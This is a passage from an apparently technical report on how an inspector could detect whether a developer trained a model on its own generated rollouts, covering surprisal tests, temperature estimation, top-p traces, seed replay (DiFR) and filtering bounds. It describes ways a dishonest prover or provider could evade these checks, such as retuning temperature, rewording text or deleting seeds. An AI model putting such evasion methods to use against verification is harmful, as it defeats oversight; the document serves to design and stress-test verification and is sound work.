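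Nobody appears to have measured excess surprisal across a gap like that, but a crude extrapolation is discouraging. If each update changed the probabilities independently of the last, the shift would grow with the square root of the number of updates, so a shift of 0.017 after one update would reach 0.45 after 700. About 22% of the probability would have moved. With the same difference of 3 nats, the excess surprisal could then change by as much as 0.67 nats, more than the assumed gap for external text. A real run could drift faster, because rewards push successive updates in similar directions, or slower, if the model stops improving.

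The direction is also hard to predict. In their preliminary runs, Jaghouar and colleagues saw the model's entropy fall at first, then rise after about 150 steps, shortly before training collapsed. Under the older checkpoint, rollouts will tend to look too predictable after entropy has fallen and too surprising after it has risen. The verifier could widen its tolerance to allow for both, but it would then flag more external text as the model's own.

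More checkpoints would be better, and saving them may take less storage than expected. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of a model's weights do not change from one update to the next when rounded to the 16-bit precision the model runs on. Even after eight updates, more than 98% are unchanged. Reinforcement learning updates are too small to change most of the rounded values. For a model with 7 billion weights, they could send the changes from one update as a 140 MB file instead of sending all 14 GB of weights, and the receiver could reconstruct the weights exactly.

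They designed this for sending weights to workers, but a prover could store the same files. A thousand updates would take about 140 GB instead of 14 TB. The verifier could then rebuild the weights that generated any rollout, as long as the prover had recorded their version. If the prover kept only widely spaced checkpoints, the verifier could recover the weights between them by replaying the updates, which would take roughly as much compute as training that segment again.

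### The reversed incentive

INTELLECT-2 and grail pay a worker if its rollouts match the expected model and remove it if they don't, so workers want their rollouts to match. A prover who has passed off self-generated solutions as licensed data wants those solutions to look as if its model could not have written them. The success of the live checks is therefore weak evidence that a similar test would find hidden rollouts.

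Cheating is hard for a worker because it has to produce text that is likely under the expected model without running that model, and substitutes that take less computation tend to produce some unlikely tokens. The prover already has the model and doesn't need to save computation. It only has to change the text enough to break the match with the model while keeping the text useful for training, and a different sampling temperature or some light rewording might be enough.

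The prover can also withhold most of the information that makes the live checks strong. In the live runs, workers must supply fingerprints and log-probabilities to be paid, and the project chooses their prompts. Solutions presented as licensed data would come with no fingerprints, since a publisher's human programmers have no hidden states to record, and perhaps without the real prompts. The prover could also generate the solutions with weights from a side branch of training that never appears in the transcript.

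A pass would also mean something different to an inspector. Grail's percentile check looks for probabilities that are too low, and its designers set it to avoid banning honest workers, not to reject everything that other authors might write. Standard code, for example, would pass regardless of who wrote it. That does no harm to a validator, but an inspector would have to know how often external solutions pass, which neither project needed to measure.

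The live checks would apply more directly if the prover gained from a match between the samples and the claimed model. Suppose a treaty let a developer train a model on its own rollouts but not on those of a more capable model, and the developer declared 10,000 solutions as rollouts from a particular checkpoint. The inspector could demand fingerprints and log-probabilities recorded when the solutions were generated, and a low 10th percentile of token probability across many solutions would count against the declaration. Like grail's workers, the developer would have a reason to avoid unlikely tokens.

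## Sampling temperature and random seeds: the DiFR experiments

In the basic test, the model's own text has an expected excess surprisal of zero only if the model wrote it at a temperature of 1. INTELLECT-2 and grail could choose the settings their workers used. But a prover who passes off its model's solutions as licensed data won't report a temperature, so the verifier has to assume one or estimate it from the text.

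### Text sampled at 0.7

In the running example, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.8 after "Sort", and "your" 0.2. A temperature of 0.7 changes these to 0.879 and 0.121. Under the original probabilities, the average surprisal of the text it writes is

0.879 × 0.223 + 0.121 × 1.609 = 0.391

The entropy is 0.500, so the excess surprisal is about −0.11 nats. If the verifier applies the same temperature before scoring, which takes no extra forward pass, the average surprisal and the entropy are both 0.369 and the excess is zero again.

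The surprisal at this position has a standard deviation of 0.55 nats, so the standard error over 500 such positions is 0.025. The excess is therefore more than four standard errors below zero, and a two-sided test would conclude that the model did not generate the data.

For temperatures close to 1, the expected excess is roughly (*T* − 1) × σ², where σ is the standard deviation per token. With the illustrative σ of 0.8, a temperature of 0.9 gives an excess of −0.064. That is 1.8 standard errors below zero for a 500-token solution, which the verifier might miss, and 3.6 for a 2,000-token solution.

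### What reinforcement learning runs use

Most published runs sample at a temperature of exactly 1. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) describes 1.0 as the default in most work on reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) lists a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 1.0 (no truncation) for the rollouts of all four training methods it compares. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also uses a temperature of 1.0.

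The training formulas average over the model's own output distribution. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows that sampling at a temperature other than the one the formulas assume changes the distribution being averaged over. The rollouts are therefore off-policy even if they come from the current weights.

Some runs use other temperatures. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on rollouts sampled at 0.6 and at 1.2. In the two-word example, those temperatures would give an excess of −0.15 and +0.05. The program that generated the rollouts recorded each token's log-probability before applying the temperature, so a verifier with those records would still have to work out the temperature.

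A prover who stores rollouts and later trains on them by ordinary fine-tuning has less reason to keep the sampling temperature at 1. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned small models on text the models had generated, sampling at a temperature of 1.0 but with a top-p of 0.95 and two repetition penalties. The verifier would have to reproduce the penalties too, because they also change the probabilities. Solutions saved while evaluating a model may have been sampled with different settings again, since *Trust Region Policy Distillation* uses a top-p of 0.7 for its validation runs.

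### Estimating the temperature from the text

Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, estimates a text's temperature by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the temperature that makes the text most probable. A model first gives each possible token a raw score *u*, called a logit, and the probability of a token at temperature *T* is proportional to exp(*u*/*T*). The slope of the text's log-likelihood with respect to *T* is

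(1/*T*²) × sum over positions of (expected logit − logit of the token that occurred)

The best-fitting temperature is the one where this slope is zero, so the observed logits add up to what the model would expect.

This condition removes the evidence that the basic test relies on. At temperature *T*, a token's surprisal minus the entropy equals the expected logit minus the observed one, divided by *T*. If the observed and expected logits have the same average over the text, the average of surprisal minus entropy is exactly zero, regardless of who wrote the text.

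Suppose an outside author writes "the" after "Sort" 90% of the time. When the text is scored at a temperature of 1, the excess is −0.14. At the best-fitting temperature, 0.63, the model would also write "the" 90% of the time, so the excess is zero. If the text contained only this kind of choice, nothing would distinguish the author from the model.

Real text contains many kinds of choices, and one temperature can't fit them all. Suppose the same author, at an equal number of other positions, chooses between two words that the model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and picks the first only 26% of the time. The best-fitting temperature for the whole text is now almost exactly 1, and the average excess is zero. But the excess is −0.14 at the "Sort" positions and +0.14 at the others, whereas text generated by the model would average zero at both. A verifier who fits the temperature should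 therefore compare positions where the model gave one word a high probability with positions where it didn't, or look at the whole distribution of surprisals.

The fitted temperature alone is weak evidence of who wrote a text. Mikhaylovskiy had several families of models write 200-token texts at temperatures from near 0 to 2.4 and found that, for most models, the estimate was close to the true setting except at the extremes. At very low temperatures the output barely changes with the setting, so the setting can't be recovered, but nearly every token will be the model's first choice. He then used Qwen3 14B Base to estimate the temperature of human writing, with 300 texts from each of nine collections. The averages ranged from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for jokes and news. A model trained to predict human text should produce similar text at a temperature of 1, so the verifier should expect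 a fitted value near 1 for a human programmer's code too.

The spread of fitted temperatures between texts might be more useful. If σ is 0.8, the fitted temperature of a 500-token solution that the model sampled at temperature 1 has a standard error of about 0.06. The fitted temperatures of Mikhaylovskiy's Python texts had a standard deviation of 0.15. Some of that spread may come from short texts, but if 10,000 solutions varied that much, it would be unlikely that one model had sampled them all at one temperature.

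The verifier also loses less by fitting one temperature to the whole collection than by fitting one to each solution, because only the overall average is then forced to zero and individual solutions can still stand out. But a single fitted temperature works badly for a mixture. If the model wrote 3,000 of the solutions at 0.7 and people wrote the rest, the fitted value would probably suit neither group. The verifier might do better to test a few common temperatures, such as 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6, and allow for the extra false alarms each one adds.

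### Tokens that top-p rules out

Top-p sampling can leave a clearer trace than temperature. After "Sort the", the model gives "list" a probability of 0.5, "numbers" 0.4 and "values" 0.1. With a top-p of 0.85, the program keeps "list" and "numbers", which together reach 0.9, drops "values", and rescales the other two to 0.56 and 0.44. The excess surprisal at this position falls to −0.15, much as it would at a low temperature, but the program will never write "values".

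Suppose the verifier suspects a top-p of 0.95, and external text puts 4% of its tokens outside the allowed set. A 2,000-token sample would then contain about 80 such tokens. A truncated sampler should produce none, though small numerical differences between computers cause a few. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) measured this in *DiFR* by generating text with a top-p of 0.95, limited to the 50 most likely tokens at each step, and recomputing the allowed sets afterward. For two models with 8 billion weights, about 0.05% of the tokens fell outside, or one in 2,000. For a larger model, the share was between 0.01% and 0.24%, depending on the hardware and software.

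Fitting a temperature doesn't remove the evidence from excluded tokens, because that evidence doesn't depend on the average. If 4% of the tokens in external text are excluded, only about one in 3,500 samples of 200 tokens would contain none. Formulaic code would have a lower rate of excluded tokens.

Finding excluded tokens doesn't show that the model didn't write the text, because it may have sampled without truncation. At a top-p of 1.0, up to 5% of the model's own tokens fall outside the 0.95 set. The evidence is therefore useful only if the prover truncated, and the usual reinforcement-learning settings don't include truncation.

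If the verifier doesn't know the top-p setting, it can compute for each token the total probability of all the tokens the model ranked higher. For "values" this is 0.9. A sampler with a top-p of 0.95 never picks a token whose total is 0.95 or more. A sharp cutoff in these totals across thousands of solutions would therefore reveal the truncation and its setting. Scoring under an older checkpoint would blur the cutoff. As a rough guide to how much, when Karvonen and colleagues generated text with the weights rounded to 4 bits, about 1% of the tokens fell outside the allowed set.

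### Checking a model provider without the seed

Karvonen and colleagues, like the designers of TOPLOC, wanted customers to be able to check that a company is running the model it advertises. They tested three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only part of its 30 billion weights for each token. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in nine configurations. Five were honest, with the same settings on different hardware or software. In the other four, the provider

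- rounded the weights to 4 bits,
- rounded the model's stored working memory of earlier tokens (the KV cache) to 8 bits,
- sampled at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or
- used the wrong random seed.

The simplest check is the cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the answer under the correct model. It doesn't subtract the entropy, but all the configurations answered the same prompts, so the entropy was roughly comparable. The DiFR experiments also included a variant with a top-p of 0.85 instead of 0.95. The table gives average surprisals in nats, excluding the few tokens that the verifier's filter removed.

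| Model | Correct settings | Temperature 1.1 | Top-p 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

For Llama, either change moved the average by more than 0.1 nats, a third of the 0.3 nats assumed earlier for external text. The Qwen models have lower entropy per token and their averages moved much less, so a wrong guess about the settings would probably matter less for them.

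Cross-entropy could detect rounding, but it needed roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples as a method that uses the seed. It was also easy to evade. Rounding Llama's weights to 4 bits raised the average surprisal from 0.50 to 0.56. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the rounded model's temperature to 0.89 to bring the average back down, the cross-entropy detector fell to near chance. Lowering the temperature to 0.96 had the same effect for the rounded cache.

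The attack may be somewhat weaker than it looks, because the detector flagged only averages above the honest value. The tuned 4-bit model's average was 0.46, a little below that value, so a two-sided test on enough tokens might have caught it. For Qwen3-8B, though, the tuned average was within 0.01 nats of the honest one, which leaves very little to detect. Like a verifier who fits a temperature, the provider brings the average into line while the rest of the distribution stays different.

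### Using the seed

A computer generates "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Most programs for running language models use this sequence to choose tokens by the Gumbel-max method. For each token in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. This method selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it at that temperature. Someone who knows the logits and the seed can therefore work out which token the program must have chosen.

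Karvonen and colleagues turn this into a score called Token-DiFR, short for "divergence from reference". The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the correct model once to get the logits at every position. It regenerates the random numbers from the seed, adds them to the logits, and finds the token with the highest total. The score is that total minus the total of the token the provider submitted. The example below uses invented random numbers, with log-probabilities as logits and a temperature of 1.

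| Token | Log-probability | Random number | Total | Score if submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list | −0.69 | 0.20 | −0.49 | 0.7 |
| numbers | −0.92 | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0 |
| values | −2.30 | 0.50 | −1.80 | 2.0 |

The model gives "list" a higher probability, but with these random numbers an honest provider has to submit "numbers". Rounding errors of a few hundredths wouldn't change the winner here. They can change it when two totals are nearly equal, but then the score is close to zero. The verifier caps very large scores, including those of tokens that top-p rules out. It then averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

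With the right seed, 95% to nearly 100% of the tokens in honest runs matched the verifier's. With a wrong seed, 76% still matched for Llama, 79% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Qwen3-30B, because most tokens are so predictable that the random numbers rarely matter. The evidence therefore comes from the minority of positions where more than one token was plausible. The next table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models to test, with honest runs on several kinds of hardware.

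| Tokens | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The score detected the small change in temperature poorly, though cross-entropy did detect it for this model. When the verifier and the provider used the same hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault. Tuning the temperature to match the average surprisal didn't help the provider much, because the provider had to match particular tokens, not just the average.

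At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so it needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to check five companies that offer Llama 3.1 8B. Two companies' scores were consistent with the precision they advertised. For two others, the researchers traced much of the difference to an older prompt format with a different system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. A verifier who scores the 10,000 solutions with a slightly wrong prompt format could get similarly misleading results.

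### Testing the whole distribution without a seed

A verifier without a seed can still use more than the average. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare each suspect answer with the correct model's answers to the same prompt.

The method scores an answer by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ranks, where the model's most likely token at a position has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the company under test, generates 100 from the correct model, and calculates the percentage of the 100 that score lower. If the company runs the correct model with the same settings, this percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The method then uses the Cramér–von Mises test to check whether the percentiles for 100 prompts are spread evenly.

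If every external solution falls between the 40th and 60th percentiles, the average may be 50, as it would be for the model's own text, but the bunching still distinguishes them. Ranks also help with the publisher who always writes "numbers" after "Sort the". The word's surprisal hardly differs from the entropy, but it is always the model's second choice, so its log-rank is always 0.69, while the model's own text averages 0.39 at that position. The test can still miss differences that don't affect the ranks, and Zhu and colleagues say that a score capturing every difference is generally infeasible.

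The DiFR experiments measured how often the test detected a company that replaced some share of its answers, averaged over all shares from none to all. A test that never beat its 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05, and a perfect one would score close to 1. The test scored 0.39 to 0.64 when the replacements came from models rounded to 4 bits, but only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8 bits. It did worse on programming prompts, scoring 0.14 to 0.59 for 4 bits. Missing an 8-bit copy would hardly matter to the inspector, because the copy's answers still come from a version of the prover's model.

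The test easily detected hidden instructions, at 0.86 to 0.90. It also easily detected changes in temperature or top-p, and did better than the alternatives on these. Because the test is this sensitive, the model's own solutions would fail it and look external if the verifier lacked the real prompts and settings.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to the same prompts without using probabilities. They count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the answers within each set agree with one another more than answers from different sets do, the sets probably come from different distributions. With 25 prompts, 10 answers per prompt and 50 tokens per answer, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for rounded and watermarked models. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services running Llama models,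 and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

This two-sample test would also catch the publisher who always writes "numbers", because that publisher's solutions match one another far too often. But, like Anubis, it needs several answers to each problem. The rank-based test needs only one suspect answer per prompt, plus the model's probabilities, which the verifier has. The rank-based test is also less sensitive to formatting. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, one service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the two-sample test flagged it every time until they put the space back.

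Both tests may be too strict for widely spaced checkpoints. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the rate used in some of the reinforcement-learning runs above. After 42 updates, their test detected the change more than half the time. A verifier who compared rollouts from update 1,700 with fresh samples from the checkpoint at update 1,000 should therefore expect a mismatch, even if the prover used the settings the verifier assumed. The basic test with a tolerance is better suited to such comparisons.

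The rank-based test would be feasible on a sample of the collection. To test 100 of the 10,000 solutions, the verifier would have to generate 10,000 new ones.

### When the prover denies having sampled anything

The seeded score is much stronger than any of these tests, but it requires the provider to share its seeds. A company that wants to prove it ran the right model can do that. A prover who says that a publisher's staff wrote the solutions won't report any seeds, and the verifier can't demand them without first showing that the model wrote the text.

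The verifier could still guess the seed. Researchers often set it by hand to a familiar number such as 0 or 42, and checking another seed takes new random numbers but no new forward pass. Liu and Han show that a correct guess would be easy to recognize. They took text that two small models had written with seed 42 in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and rebuilt the random numbers from the seed. The rebuilt numbers predicted 98% of the tokens, after one correction in each text where the replay had diverged. Among tokens that were not the model's most probable token, the correct seed predicted at least 97%, while another seed predicted 4%.

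Suppose 50 tokens in a 500-token solution were not the model's first choice. The verifier would predict about 48 of them with the right seed and about 2 with a wrong one. The chance of predicting 48 with a wrong seed is less than 1 in 10⁶⁰, so the verifier could test billions of seeds without a realistic risk of a false match.

A prover can prevent a successful seed search by using a long random seed for each solution and deleting it. If the prover sets no seed, vLLM samples the whole batch together, so the verifier would have to reconstruct the batch. The verifier also needs the original tokens, the prompt and the right sampling program. Failing to find a seed is therefore no evidence that people wrote the solutions.

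Careless use of seeds can be detectable even if the verifier can't find the seed. When someone gives vLLM one seed for a batch of prompts, every answer uses the same random numbers at each step. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) notes that each answer alone still follows the model's distribution, so the shared seed doesn't bias the basic test on a single solution. But the answers are no longer independent. In that study, the shares of A, B, C and D in Qwen2.5-7B's answers to multiple-choice questions varied from run to run by almost 12 times as much as they should have by chance. If a verifier pooled thousands of solutions sampled this way, their average would be much less precise than its standard error suggests.

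The same link between answers can reveal machine text. When Liu and Han sampled five models with one shared seed, 6% to 9% of the texts opened with the same three words as another text, although the prompts were different. With a separate seed for each prompt, at most 0.3% did. Coding solutions often start alike, so the verifier would have to look for unusual words that recur at the same position in unrelated solutions.

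Such mistakes do happen. Liu and Han examined data that Kazdan and colleagues published in 2025 from an experiment in which Gemma 2 27B trained on its own output. In one round, three quarters of the entries were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times, which is consistent with a program sending the same prompt 64 times with one seed. Liu and Han also mention a reinforcement-learning system in which several copies of the generating program shared one stream of random numbers.

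A seed match would be the strongest evidence of self-generation available to the verifier. Watermarking, which marks a model's text so that its owner can recognize it later, works on the same principle. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes a scheme in which a secret key and the preceding words determine the random numbers, and the owner detects the mark by recomputing them. The text still follows the model's normal distribution, so nobody without the key can detect the mark. The seed plays the same role as the key, although the prover didn't intend to leave one.

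A match would show that a program sampled the text using these random numbers and a model much like the one the verifier loaded, but not which version of the model it was. In the DiFR experiments, 92% to 93% of tokens still matched after the weights were rounded to 4 bits, and Liu and Han found that different models with the same vocabulary tend to write the same words at the same steps when they share a seed. This is partly an advantage, since a match should survive a few hundred training updates that would make an exact comparison of distributions fail. But if the prover had released an earlier version of its model, a publisher's programmer could have run that version with seed 42. The verifier would then have to replay the random numbers under the released version and each saved checkpoint to see which predicts the most tokens.

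## Filtering: training only on selected self-generated samples

A seed search works on filtered rollouts, because discarding some texts doesn't change the tokens of the rest. Filtering can bias the basic test, since the expected excess surprisal is zero across everything the model writes but not necessarily across a selected subset. A prover who stores rollouts for later fine-tuning would probably store only the successful ones. If the 10,000 solutions are what remained of 160,000 attempts after software tests, they are not a random sample of the model's output. For long samples, though, this selection can shift the test result only slightly.

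### Generating many answers and keeping the good ones

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, write out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. On a test of common-sense questions, the resulting model did about as well as a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly.

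Some details of STaR would disturb the basic test more than its filter does.

- The model always chose its most likely token. The surprisal of that token is never above the entropy, so the excess can only be zero or negative.
- When the model failed a question, the researchers put the right answer in the prompt, had the model write reasoning that led to it, and removed the answer before training. Without the hint, parts of that text may look surprising.
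- Every round of training restarted from the original model, but the previous round's fine-tuned model had written the data. A verifier who scored the data with the weights that the round started from would be using the wrong model.

*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The method samples several solutions to each problem and keeps the correct ones that use different calculations. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) argues that this wastes the information in the failed attempts. For one 7-billion-parameter math model, those attempts were more varied on harder problems.

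In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026), Qwen3-8B acted as an agent on banking, travel and office tasks, some of which included planted instructions in the data it read. It made 2,351 attempts at a temperature of 1.0, and 570 completed the task. A program that checks each action against a written policy rejected 71 of those, leaving 499, or 21% of all attempts. Yu then randomly chose at most eight of these per task, for a training set of 158, or 6.7% of all attempts. Because this second selection was random, it doesn't change what kind of text remains for a given task.

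### The exact cost of a filter

Suppose that, for a given prompt, the model writes text *y* with probability *p*(*y*), and the filter keeps a share *a* of everything it writes. The kept texts then follow a new distribution. A text that passes has probability *p*(*y*)/*a*, and a text that fails has probability zero. The ratio of new to old probability is 1/*a* for every text that passes, so the average logarithm of that ratio, which is the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the model, is exactly

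KL divergence = ln(1/*a*)

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) derives this result as part of a method for making a model's output always satisfy a rule. It also shows that, among all distributions that always satisfy the rule, the filtered one is closest to the model's. If a prover gets passing solutions another way, such as with STaR's hints, the distribution of those solutions must therefore be at least as far from the model's.

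Keeping 1 sample in 16 creates a log-likelihood gap of ln 16, or 2.77 nats, between the filtered distribution and the model's own. Spread over a 2,000-token solution, this is about 0.0014 nats per token. Yu's 21% keep rate gives a gap of about 1.55 nats, and the training set contains about 5,000 tokens per attempt. The agent may have read some of those tokens rather than written them, but even if it wrote only a tenth of them, the gap is about 0.003 nats per token.

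The ratio 1/*a* also limits the verifier's errors directly, because anything that happens to a fraction of all the model's texts can happen to at most 1/*a* times that fraction of the kept ones. With a cutoff of three standard errors, a 1-in-16 filter can raise the number of wrongly cleared samples from 27 in 10,000 to at most about 430 in 10,000. Most filters will stay far below that limit, because reaching it would require every wrongly cleared sample to pass the filter.

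Filtering requires little correction to the log-likelihood ratio. If the external author differs from the model by 0.1 nats per token, the ratio averages about 200 nats in favor of the true author over 2,000 tokens. Correcting for the filter adds 2.77 nats.

### Best-of-*n* selection

A developer can also generate *n* answers to a prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, instead of applying a fixed standard. Meta used this method to produce training data for Llama 2. Several earlier papers gave the KL divergence of the selected answers from the model as ln(*n*) − (*n* − 1)/*n*. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound. For *n* = 16, the bound is 1.84 nats, or 0.0009 per token over 2,000 tokens.

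The limit is lower than 2.77 because the best of 16 answers isn't always in the top sixteenth of the answers the model could give. About 36% of the time, all 16 fall outside it, and a filter that accepted only the top sixteenth would keep none of them.

Beirami and colleagues give an example in which the old formula is badly wrong. A model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the scorer gives 1 the higher score. With enough attempts, the selected answer is almost always 1, and the KL divergence of the selected answers from the model's distribution approaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula's value keeps growing with more attempts. The formula is accurate when every possible answer is so unlikely that the model almost never repeats itself in *n* attempts, as with long solutions.

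### How far selection can move the test

A small KL divergence doesn't determine how much the average excess surprisal changes, because a filter could happen to select on exactly that quantity. Let *X* be the total excess surprisal of a sample of *L* tokens, with a standard deviation of *s* = 0.8 × √*L*, using the illustrative 0.8 nats per token from before. *X* averages zero over everything the model writes. Assume also that *X* is sub-Gaussian, which means extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution with the same *s*. Formally, the average of exp(*λX*) is at most exp(*λ*²*s*²/2) for every *λ*.

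The discarded samples add only positive amounts to the average of exp(*λX*). The average over the kept samples alone is therefore at most 1/*a* times the average over all of them:

average of exp(*λX*) over kept samples ≤ exp(*λ*²*s*²/2) / *a*

The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. If *m* is the average of *X* over the kept samples, exp(*λm*) must obey the same limit. Taking logarithms and dividing by a positive *λ* gives

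*m* ≤ ln(1/*a*)/*λ* + *λs*²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when *λ* is √(2 ln(1/*a*))/*s*, which leaves

*m* ≤ *s* × √(2 ln(1/*a*))

Applying the same argument to −*X* gives a limit on how far the average can fall. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) proves the same formula for a researcher who computes many estimates and reports only the largest, such as the strongest correlations between genes and weight loss.

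When the filter keeps 1 sample in 16, the square root is 2.35, so the average moves by at most 2.35 standard errors regardless of length. Over 2,000 tokens, that is 0.042 nats per token. This limit is fairly tight, because if *X* were normal and the filter kept exactly the sixteenth of samples with the highest excess, the average would move by 1.97 standard errors, or 0.035 nats per token.

Solving the formula for *a* gives the acceptance rate needed for a given shift. Shifting the average by 0.3 nats per token, the level assumed earlier for external text, requires an acceptance rate of at most exp(−*L* × 0.3² / (2 × 0.8²)). For 2,000 tokens this is about e⁻¹⁴⁰, or one sample in 10⁶¹.

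| Tokens in the sample | Largest shift, keeping 1 in 16 | Largest shift, keeping 1 in 1,000 | Selection needed for a shift of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1 in 2 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1 in 10⁶¹ |

The verifier won't know the acceptance rate, because the transcript doesn't contain the discarded samples. But the limit depends on the rate only through the square root of its logarithm, so going from 1 in 16 to 1 in 1,000 raises the limit by a little over half. The verifier can allow for an unknown filter by widening the tolerance to 4.4 standard errors. Under the normal approximation, about 1 unfiltered sample in 100,000 falls outside that range, so even if the filter keeps only 1 in 1,000, the verifier would wrongly classify at most 1% of the kept samples as external. For a 500-token solution the tolerance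 is 0.16 nats, about four standard errors below the 0.3 nats of external text.

### Where the limit fails

The figure of e⁻¹⁴⁰ depends heavily on the sub-Gaussian assumption, which is doubtful so far from the average. Because surprisal is lopsided, very high totals are more common than the assumption allows. Russo and Zou extend their result to distributions with heavier tails. A cruder limit assumes nothing except a finite standard deviation:

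*m* ≤ *s* × √((1 − *a*)/*a*)

For 1 in 16 this is 3.87 standard errors, or 0.07 nats per token over 2,000 tokens, which is still small. But a selection of only 1 in 282 could produce a shift of 0.3 nats per token if nearly all of the variation in excess came from 1 rollout in 282 and the filter kept exactly those. That is far-fetched, but because it is possible, we can safely conclude only that ordinary filtering can't produce such a shift, not that the odds are one in 10⁶¹.

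Short answers are a more practical problem. Suppose an agent's whole action is a single token, and the model gives its usual action a probability of 0.9 and the successful one 0.1. If the developer keeps only the successes, every kept sample has a surprisal of 2.30 nats, while the entropy is 0.33 nats. The excess of 1.98 nats per token is more than six times the level assumed for external text, even though the model wrote every sample. If the same choice came at the end of a 500-token solution, it would add only 0.004 nats per token. A verifier could join an agent's successive actions into one long sample, provided the developer selected whole attempts rather than individual actions.

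The calculation assumes one selection per finished text, so it also fails if the developer selects repeatedly within a sample. If the developer generated 16 continuations every 100 tokens and kept the best each time, the KL divergence could reach 20 × 1.84, or 37 nats, over 2,000 tokens. The average excess could then shift by 0.15 nats per token, or by 0.3 with a selection every 25 tokens. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) describes such a method, which regularly copies the partial answers with the highest likelihood and continues from them.

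### Length limits and duplicates

Real filters usually select on something other than excess surprisal, so their effect on the average excess depends on how closely the two are related. If a filter keeps a fraction *a* of samples, and *r* is the correlation between passing the filter and a sample's excess, the average excess of the kept samples shifts by exactly *r* × √((1 − *a*)/*a*) standard errors. With a correlation of 0.1 and 1 in 16 samples kept, the shift is 0.39 standard errors, or 0.014 nats per token for a 500-token solution.

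A shift of 0.014 nats per token would be negligible for one solution but not for all 10,000. The average over their five million tokens has a standard error of about 0.0004 nats, so the shift would be almost 40 standard errors. A verifier who pools the solutions should check whether the average is within a fixed tolerance of zero instead of testing whether it is exactly zero.

Limiting rollout length has a mild effect. Cutting every rollout off at 2,000 tokens leaves the expected excess at zero, because each token's expected difference is zero whatever came before. Discarding the rollouts that run over is a form of selection, but if 90% of rollouts fit, the average excess moves by at most 0.46 standard errors. This favors samples in which the model happened to stop early. If the model gave the end-of-text token a probability of 0.01 at that point, the token adds 4.6 nats, or 0.009 per token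 in a 500-token solution.

Keeping only correct samples also tends to remove long ones. In *BARREL* (2025), wrong answers were considerably longer than right ones for all five models tested. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) counts reasoning as wrong if it reaches the token limit before finishing, and a developer's automatic grader would probably do the same.

Removing duplicates raises the average surprisal of the selected samples, because likely texts are repeated most often. Suppose that, in 16 attempts at a short problem, the model writes one solution 12 times, another 3 times and a third once, in line with their probabilities. The average surprisal of the 16 is 0.70 nats per text. Keeping one copy of each solution raises it to 1.58, an increase of 0.88 nats. That would be 0.04 nats per token in a 20-token answer but under 0.002 in a 500-token one, and long solutions rarely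 repeat word for word. The filter in rejection-sampling fine-tuning is stricter, since it treats solutions with the same calculations as duplicates even if their wording differs.

Some newer methods discard easy questions. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) has the model write its own problems and answers, then solve each problem several times, and drops a problem if every attempt agrees with the original answer. Suppose the model gives one answer to a problem 90% of the time and the developer samples eight attempts. If the original answer is the common one, the problem is dropped 43% of the time. If the original answer is a rare one, the problem is almost always kept. The common answer's share of the kept data therefore falls from 90% to about 84%. The method also requires the answer to stay the same when the model rewords the question, which should favor common answers, so the net effect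 is hard to predict.

### Do correct answers look more likely?

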